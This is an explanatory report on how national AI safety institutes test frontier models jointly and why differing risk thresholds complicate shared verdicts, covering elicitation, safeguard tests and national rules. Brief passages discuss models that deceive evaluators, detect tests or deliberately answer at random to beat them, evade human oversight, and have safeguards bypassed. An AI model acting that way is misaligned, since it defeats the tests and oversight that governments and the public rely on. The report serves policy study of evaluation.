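# Joint AI testing between national AI safety institutes: how countries with different risk thresholds can test together

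## National AI safety institutes and what a joint test is

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests or studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the European Union had followed by the end of 2024. Official names vary (safety institute, security institute, centre, office), and the term "national institute" covers all of them. They mostly work on large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which a handful of companies build and release in many countries at once.

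Since 2024, some national institutes have tested models together. A joint test is a test of one or more AI models that two or more national institutes plan, run or interpret together. Joint testing is attractive because people who can test such models well are scarce, and developers would rather open an unreleased model to one group than to several. But each institute's government has its own risk threshold, meaning a level of expected harm above which it judges a risk unacceptable, and its own laws for acting on unacceptable risks. The same test result can therefore lead one country to hold a model back and another to do nothing.

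### How an institute tests a model

An institute first needs access to the model. This ranges from using the same interface as any customer to using a model the developer has not yet released to the public, perhaps with some protective filters switched off. A test made before public release is called a pre-deployment test, and it is valuable because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

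The testers then have to decide what to measure, such as what the model can do at its best or how it performs in ordinary use. A bank choosing a customer-service assistant cares about ordinary use, while a government worried about a determined attacker needs to know what the model can do at its best. The national institutes that cooperate internationally agree that evaluators should set this objective before they begin, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

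Finding the best case takes elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and configuring a model so that a test shows what it can do. Testers may rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, or let it try again after a failure. These choices change the score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a certain kind of hacking exercise. An institute that allows one attempt at each of 100 such exercises will record about 30 successes. An institute that tests the same model but allows five attempts at each exercise, and counts it as solved if any of them works, will record about 83, because the chance of five independent failures is 0.7 to the fifth power, or roughly 17%.

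Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a mock company network. Safeguard tests examine the measures that stop a model from doing harm it is capable of, such as refusals, filters and access limits. For example, a model may be able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen but refuse when a user asks. A safeguard test measures how much skill and time someone needs to get past that refusal. A government needs both results because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose safeguards can be bypassed with a simple trick.

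Scoring is harder when the model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of actions with little human prompting. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. The final booking may look correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only the full record of its steps would reveal the mistake. He said there is still no standard process for such tests. Customers also usually use a model as part of a larger system, such as a hospital's appointment assistant, which combines the model with databases and extra filters. Testing the model alone can miss faults in the rest of the system.

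The final step is the report, which should describe each test separately, including the elicitation used, and state the main findings so that a non-specialist can follow them. Its readers may be the developer, the public or a minister. In November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The letter was advice, and the government remained responsible for deciding what to do about it.

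### Powers and budgets

Most institutes have no power to demand access to a model or to forbid one. According to AI Security Institute pages, the UK institute, which changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, a reported White House request to developers interrupted its early access for 17 days. Money is less of a problem. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP did not say what period the money covers, so the yearly amount is unclear.

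The US centre is far smaller and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

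The US centre has no statutory basis. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would write it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but by 17 September none of the AI bills the committee had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The centre instead works through voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

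An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before sharing them with other trusted partners. It authorises no compulsory licence or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews mandatory. Even if it passed, the National Security Agency would hold the right of access and make the recommendations on which release would generally depend.

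It is also somewhat unclear who directs the US centre. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings, while other observers expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

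The centre has no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. It still publishes other material, such as guidance on incident response, which a NIST news page lists under the centre's new name. A foreign institute that wants the centre's findings on a particular model may now have to get them privately, and would want to know who had edited them.

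The EU's AI Office is the main exception among the institutes because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, require access to evaluate it, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it can also back these demands with fines. South Korea is the next closest case, but its science ministry holds the powers rather than its institute.

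| Institute | Legal basis | Power to compel access | Budget, where known | May it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Directorate of a government department; no statute of its own | No | About $80 million a year, implied by the Associated Press ratio; £120 million extra announced in October 2026 | No |
| US | Centre within NIST; no statute of its own | No; voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | No |
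| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act | Yes, through the Commission | – | Yes, through the Commission |
| Japan | Part of a government-affiliated IT agency since February 2024 | No | – | No |
| Singapore | University research centre that the government designated in 2024 | No | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | No |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | No; the science ministry may investigate suspected breaches | – | No; the ministry may order a developer to end a breach |
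| Canada | Part of the federal innovation department; no statute of its own | No | C$50 million over five years (2024) | No |
| France | Joins existing state bodies under the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat; no separate legal entity | No | – | No |
| Australia | Part of the industry department; announced in November 2025 | No | A$29.9 million (2025) | No |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined the international network in 2024 | No | – | No |

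A "no" in the last column means that the people who run the test do not decide what follows from it. The country may still have other powers to act. France, for example, is subject to the AI Act, and any government may have general laws on security or consumer protection that it could apply to a model.

### The Network

These ten members form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), or the Network. It grew out of a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not members, and Kenya joined without having signed. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

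The Network took its present name in December 2025, when the US centre hosted the members in San Diego and the UK became coordinator for 2026. The new name dropped "safety" and added "measurement". The change suited the US government, whose aims in the Network include promoting innovation and reflecting American values, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The US centre's mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A US centre with that mandate and an EU office that enforces a regulation are unlikely to agree on which models are too dangerous to sell, but they may well agree on how to count a model's successes in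 a hacking exercise.

### Three forms of joint test

In a parallel test, each institute tests the same model independently, and then they compare results. This duplicates work, but if two teams with separate tools both conclude that the model can break into a mock network, the finding is more credible than if only one had tested it. If they disagree, they have to look for the cause, which may just be that they allowed the model different numbers of attempts.

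In a divided test, each institute does part of the work. One might take cyberattacks and another biology, depending on the experts each employs. The work can also be divided by language, because safeguards that hold in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. Network members agree that evaluations should take account of this. Division saves effort, but no institute checks another's share, so a government that relies on the full results has to trust its partners for the parts its own institute did not test.

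In a pooled test, one team drawn from several institutes follows one protocol and produces one set of results. The partners settle scoring and elicitation beforehand, so they have no discrepancies to reconcile afterwards. However, a mistake in the protocol affects all of them. Pooling is also the most demanding form for the developer, which must give staff from every participating government access to the same model. An exercise can combine forms. For example, institutes might divide the languages among themselves and run a few tasks in parallel as a check.

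### Methods, results and verdicts

Institutes can share three things through any joint test. One is methods, meaning the tasks, software, scoring rules and ways of eliciting a model's best performance. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The Network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, and Burnham has since offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. A country that adopts another's method does not commit itself to anything about a particular model.

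A result records what a model did under stated conditions, for example that it solved 14 of 20 hacking exercises with five attempts at each and its filters off. An institute that uses another's result has to trust that institute's competence and honesty, and needs enough detail to judge both. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding material that could do harm, such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument.

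A verdict is a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable and what should happen next. Given those 14 exercises out of 20, one government might require the developer to limit the model to vetted customers, and another might allow it on general sale. Both could read the result correctly and still differ, because they have different risk thresholds and legal powers. A country that accepted the other's verdict would also be accepting its risk threshold, so disagreement about acceptable risk is a much greater obstacle to sharing verdicts than to sharing methods or results.

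The separation is incomplete, because the decision a government intends to make influences which results its institute looks for. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if these give a signal. This is sensible for one country, but an institute whose government would act only on a very severe capability may stop early, with a result that isn't detailed enough for a partner whose government would act on a milder one.

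## What a risk threshold is

A threshold is a level set in advance that calls for action once a model passes it. The action could be a closer inspection, an extra safeguard or a decision not to release the model. Governments and companies set thresholds in terms of computation, capability or risk. They often say "threshold" without saying which kind they mean, which can make their positions look more alike than they are.

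### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Developers can estimate the total before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's since-rescinded executive order both used compute to pick out models for scrutiny because developers can estimate it without testing the model.

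Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Some liked compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others thought that developers could game them or that they would soon be out of date. Most agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

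A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a government or company treats a model as dangerous unless it has safeguards. An example is the ability to help someone without scientific training make a known biological weapon. Testers can look for such an ability with a fixed set of questions, which is cheap, or with specialists who probe the model over days or weeks. They can also run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

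The term has a second meaning that could confuse a joint test. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners count safeguards as part of the threshold, so a dangerous but well-protected model doesn't cross it. Others count ability alone and treat safeguards as the response to a crossing. Two institutes could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Counting ability alone is simpler, because the answer stays the same when the developer changes a filter. Some experts also use "red lines" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards the model has.

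A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity. For example, a government might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing over 1,000 people. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading developers, uses a similar definition. No test measures risk directly, so analysts have to estimate it from past incidents, expert opinion and assumptions about how an attack would unfold.

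A risk threshold should state both likelihood and severity. A 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths each come to one expected death, but a government may fear the second far more.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a government is willing to accept for a given benefit. No measurement of a model can reveal it. A government might accept a level of risk from a model that speeds up medical research but refuse the same level from one that writes advertisements, so it can set different thresholds for the two models without changing its risk tolerance.

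The wording of a capability threshold can also imply a risk tolerance without stating it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic described a model as "substantially" lowering the barriers to an attack if it brought a non-expert up to expert level. Raman and colleagues would use the same word for a much smaller improvement, and they infer that Anthropic had a higher risk tolerance than they recommend.

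### From a score to a decision

A government needs a lot of judgement to get from a test score to a decision. It has to infer a capability from the score, imagine how that capability could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, allow for safeguards, and compare the result with its threshold.

Before Meta released its Llama 3 models, testers asked teams to write fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others had the model as well. Specialists then scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and probability of success. Suppose two institutes run a similar study together and find that the average plan scores 30 out of 100 without the model and 52 with it, while trained experts score 70.

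Even this score depends on how much biology the participants know, how long they have and how strictly the specialists mark. But the partners can settle all three in their protocol, and if they disagree about the marking, they can have the plans marked again.

The institutes then have to infer what the model can do. A better plan on paper doesn't prove that its author could carry it out in a laboratory. Raman and colleagues reported that models fell short in 2023 when researchers combined knowledge tests with tests of operational feasibility. Models have improved greatly since, but someone still has to judge how well a written plan predicts success in practice. Biologists from two institutes might well agree on this, especially if the joint test includes some practical work.

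The harm scenario is harder to agree on because it depends on who would use the model. An amateur might gain a lot from basic instruction, whereas a state laboratory would gain little. But the risk from instructing an amateur could be tolerable if the amateur can't get the materials. Whether they can depends on how well countries control the sale of those materials, which a test of the model can't measure.

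To judge likelihood and severity, analysts then have to estimate how many people would seriously attempt an attack each year, how much the model would raise their chance of success and how many people would die. Intelligence agencies and health ministries know more about this than AI testers do, and they may not share what they know with foreign partners.

Safeguards then lower the estimate, but by an uncertain amount. A joint safeguard test can show that skilled testers needed, say, 20 hours to get past the model's refusals, but not how many real attackers would give up before then. Raman and colleagues recommended leaving safeguards out of some thresholds because, in early 2025, they considered nearly all of them unreliable.

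The last step is to compare the remaining risk with the threshold. The invented figures below show two governments that accept the same joint test and have the same threshold.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the joint test | 22-point improvement | 22-point improvement |
| Serious attempts per year | 5 | 1 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
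| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Added expected deaths per year, without safeguards | 100 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | None | 90% |
| Added expected deaths per year, with safeguards | 100 | 1 |
| Risk threshold (added expected deaths per year) | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Hold the model back | Allow release |

Government A's final estimate is a hundred times Government B's, although they agree about the test. The joint test settled the first row and perhaps what that row implies about the model's ability. Each government based the remaining rows on its own assumptions. To act together, two countries therefore need to compare those assumptions as well as their thresholds.

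### Why not decide by risk alone?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung concluded in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that it is too early for governments to skip capability thresholds and forbid any model whose estimated risk is too high, even if harm is what they care about.

Koessler and her co-authors regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. They argue that a threshold is meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, and a risk threshold limits risk directly. It might require, for example, that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A model's abilities matter because of the harm they could lead to, so a capability threshold also needs some account of why that ability would create too much risk.

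They add that evaluators find it harder to tell reliably whether a model exceeds a risk threshold than whether it exceeds a capability threshold. A threshold that evaluators can't check reliably is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

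Government A could do this by working backwards. It accepts 5 added deaths per year and expects 5 attempts, each of which would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. It can therefore tolerate an added chance of success of 5 ÷ (5 × 10,000), or 1 in 10,000 per attempt. Its biologists would then look for the uplift score that corresponds to this chance and make it the capability threshold. Government B expects only one attempt and trusts the safeguards to stop 90% of attempts, so it can tolerate an added chance of 1 in 200, fifty times higher. The two governments would set very different capability thresholds despite having the same risk threshold.

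According to Raman and colleagues, Koessler and her co-authors also advise setting a stricter risk threshold when analysts have considered fewer scenarios or when the threshold covers a shorter period. Considering fewer scenarios calls for a stricter threshold because the unexamined ones also add to the total risk. A limit for one month should also be lower than a limit for a year.

One objection is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of harms that have never happened. There is no record of pandemics caused with the help of AI from which to calculate a rate. Estimates vary widely even for laboratory accidents, which have a longer history. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that estimated an accidental release could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If each such pandemic killed 80 million, the expected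 deaths would be between about 6,000 and 143,000 per year, and critics disputed the assumptions behind the estimates. If such figures are too unreliable for deciding about one model, it seems odd to use them to set a capability threshold for every model.

This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to reject the argument. A rough range is sometimes enough. If a government's limit for laboratory accidents were 1,000 expected deaths per year, both ends of Gryphon's range would exceed it, and the dispute would matter much less. Analysts who set a capability threshold in advance also have time to consult widely and add a safety margin, whereas a developer estimating risk just before a launch has a commercial reason to choose a low figure.

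Anyone who picks a capability threshold still has to make assumptions about who would misuse the model and how much damage they would do, even if they never write them down. For a joint test, it is better to have these assumptions in writing, because a foreign partner can challenge an assumption of five serious attempts per year but can do little with a statement that a model gives "meaningful" help to terrorists.

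The objection is strongest for harms such as an AI system escaping human control, for which there isn't even a comparable record. For these harms, it may be better to base the threshold on an ability that testers can look for, and to set it well below the level that people fear.

### The thresholds proposed at Berkeley

Raman and colleagues took roughly this cautious approach. They proposed "intolerable risk thresholds" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Most are closer to capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do without giving a likelihood of harm. A model would cross the cyberattack threshold, for example, if it had enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks.

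The CBRN thresholds are more exact. A model crosses one if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points, or if it improves the accuracy or completeness of a plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale. If testers use another measure and compare people with experts, a model crosses the threshold when it takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, with a gain of at least 10 points.

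These alternatives can conflict. In the imagined joint study, the model improved plans by 22 points, which is below the 25-point cutoff. But the gap between non-experts and experts was 40 points, so the model closed 55% of it. One institute could score the plans by accuracy and report that the model had not crossed the threshold, while its partner could compare the same participants with experts and report that it had.

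The Berkeley researchers derived the thresholds by comparing the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with government guidance, and by consulting experts at a roundtable and an online workshop in late 2024. They aimed to set the thresholds at a "substantial" increase in danger, more than detectable but less than severe. They stayed below "severe" to leave a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability and attackers may get past its safeguards. They wanted thresholds that were "good, not perfect" and erred on the side of safety.

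The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic already used, so it came from one company's practice and not from a calculation of how much harm a society would accept. The risk it allows could be small or large, depending on the attacker's chances at the other stages of an attack. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and the model adds 25 points at one of them. If the attacker has a 10% chance at each of the other three, the overall chance of success rises by 1 in 4,000. If the attacker has a 50% chance at each, it rises by about 1 in 32. On Government A's assumptions about attempts and deaths, these increases would cause about 12 and 1,560 added deaths per year, respectively. Both exceed its limit of 5, so a threshold that its designers considered cautious would be too lax for Government A. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, users would add likelihood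 estimates and an explicit statement of risk tolerance.

Raman and colleagues are more tentative about their threshold for deception, which covers models that mislead evaluators about their abilities. Such deception would undermine every other test. Since testers can't yet detect it reliably, they suggest measuring whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model that guesses will be right about half the time. They would treat a model that is right at least 60% of the time as an intolerable risk, unless there is strong evidence that its goals match its developers' intentions. They admit that a model could defeat this test by deliberately answering at random. A joint test would have the same weakness, because a model could fool both institutes if they use the same questions.

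### The promises made at Seoul

Governments and companies made promises about thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

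The companies could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. They agreed to take input from trusted actors, including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. The commitments didn't mention the governments of other countries where people would use the same model.

The next day at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their examples were evading human oversight and helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals before the next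 summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was weaker, as they didn't describe the thresholds as shared or promise to adopt any. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, explained that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Governments thus took on the intermediate step of judging how bad a harm could be and left the final decision on release to the companies. This may have made agreement easier, since no government had to reveal how much risk it would tolerate.

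The companies largely produced the documents they had promised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted nine new policies by March 2025, as well as similar documents from IBM and Samsung (METR, 2025). Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not disclosed how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind described its misuse thresholds qualitatively and gave few details of the analysis behind them. A foreign institute could therefore learn which abilities worried a company, but not how much risk it was prepared to accept.

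The governments' plan seems to have faded, and no shared thresholds appear to have come out of the Paris summit. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, reported that the summit ended with a modest statement that the United States and the UK did not support. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

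Their survey, conducted between the two summits, suggests why progress was difficult. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable and enforceable, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. But they did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool at all. The survey had no question about this, so more experts may have had such doubts than said so.

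The ministers at Seoul also planned for their institutes to share best practices and work together on testing guidelines. This part of the plan has made more progress, as the Network's July 2026 best practice document shows.

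## The thresholds countries apply today

The governments that met at Seoul did not produce shared thresholds, and each has since either made its own rules or had none. These rules mostly define which developers have duties and seldom define how much risk is too much. Several require developers to have a threshold but don't set its level. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a duty | What counts as unacceptable | Who decides | What follows |
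|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | No numerical limit; under the Code of Practice, developers write their own criteria | The developer, subject to the Commission | Tests, mitigation and incident reports; possible restriction, withdrawal and fines |
| US (federal) | Nothing compulsory; a classified level of hacking ability opens a voluntary review | No published criterion | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify; the developer decides on release | Up to 30 days' government access |
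| California | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | No limit, but a definition of "catastrophic risk" | The developer | Published framework and reports; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The developer | As in California, with faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations |
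| UK | Nothing specific to frontier models | No criterion | The developer | Voluntary tests and government advice |
| South Korea | Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two further conditions | No limit | The developer, under the science ministry's supervision | Risk management; fines for ignoring a corrective order |
| Japan | Any business use of AI | No criterion | The developer | A general duty to cooperate with the government, without penalties |
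| Singapore | Nothing specific to frontier models | No criterion | The developer | Voluntary guidance and testing |
| China | A public AI service able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Prohibited content, with fixed pass rates in a technical standard | The internet regulator | Security assessment and filing |

None of these governments has published a level of expected harm above which it would keep a frontier model off the market. The compute thresholds also differ. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties in the EU, but the model falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

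### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would just qualify. Its developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable or widely used.

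The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But the Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition covers significant effects on the EU market from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

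The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories have to consider at least four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

For each of these, a signatory sets out "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger defined mainly by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory explains how it will judge whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards weaken. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk.

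The Code therefore requires each developer to choose a capability threshold and justify it by the risk that remains, but sets neither the threshold nor the acceptable level of remaining risk. One developer could set its top cyber tier at the ability to break into a small company's network, and another at the ability to break into a well-defended bank, and both would have followed the procedure. The AI Office can object to the laxer threshold, and the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such disputes could eventually lead to a common European level, but enforcement only began in August 2026, so foreign institutes can't yet infer one from the Commission's decisions.

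### The US federal government

The US government has set its own threshold and classified it. The June order on voluntary access, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs several agencies to develop a secret set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House advisers and the federal cybersecurity agency.

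A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may grant the 30 days' early access, and the developer and the government together choose which trusted partners receive the model next. These might include operators of critical infrastructure, who would get time to repair their systems before attackers could use the model. Meeting the threshold starts this process but doesn't mark a model as unacceptable, and the order has no criterion for refusing a release.

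On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for these reviews. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The tests cover only cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The main federal process therefore does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which are central to the EU's Code.

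The White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its review, and people familiar with the matter told Politico that it would cover only the most advanced American models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports both points and defends the secrecy, arguing that the review mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new models. A state has reason to keep knowledge of offensive hacking to itself, and no agency can yet certify a model as safe.

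Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government could publish the threshold while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy points to export controls, which for decades have specified the encryption key lengths and computing performance that bring a product under the rules. Officials kept their assessment methods classified, but companies could work out their obligations. Hacking ability is harder than key length to express as one number, but the government could still publish a compute figure or a plain description of the abilities that trigger a review without revealing any test questions.

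The secrecy is also a problem for joint testing. The UK institute could run a hacking test with the US centre, agree on every score and still not learn whether the model had crossed the American threshold.

The federal government can also act without relying on a threshold. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. De Mooy counts 19 days and describes the directive as an export-control order. Officials acted on evidence that outsiders had no clear way to review, while the voluntary framework was still unfinished.

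Federal testing was informal before the order too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for publishing the tests.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to putting a number on unacceptable harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a severity but not a likelihood, and a full risk threshold needs both. For example, the law doesn't specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths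 is "material".

The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, "with no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervises it, but would count if the model carried it out alone.

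California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds but requires it to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek fines if it doesn't.

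One weakness of the law is that a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives nobody the power to reject a threshold for being too high, although publication gives critics, customers and other governments a chance to notice a lax one. Legislators would have struggled to defend a specific capability level, which might be out of date within a year.

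New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Illinois has also legislated on frontier models, so developers that operate nationally have to follow several state laws while the federal process remains voluntary.

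### The UK and Asia

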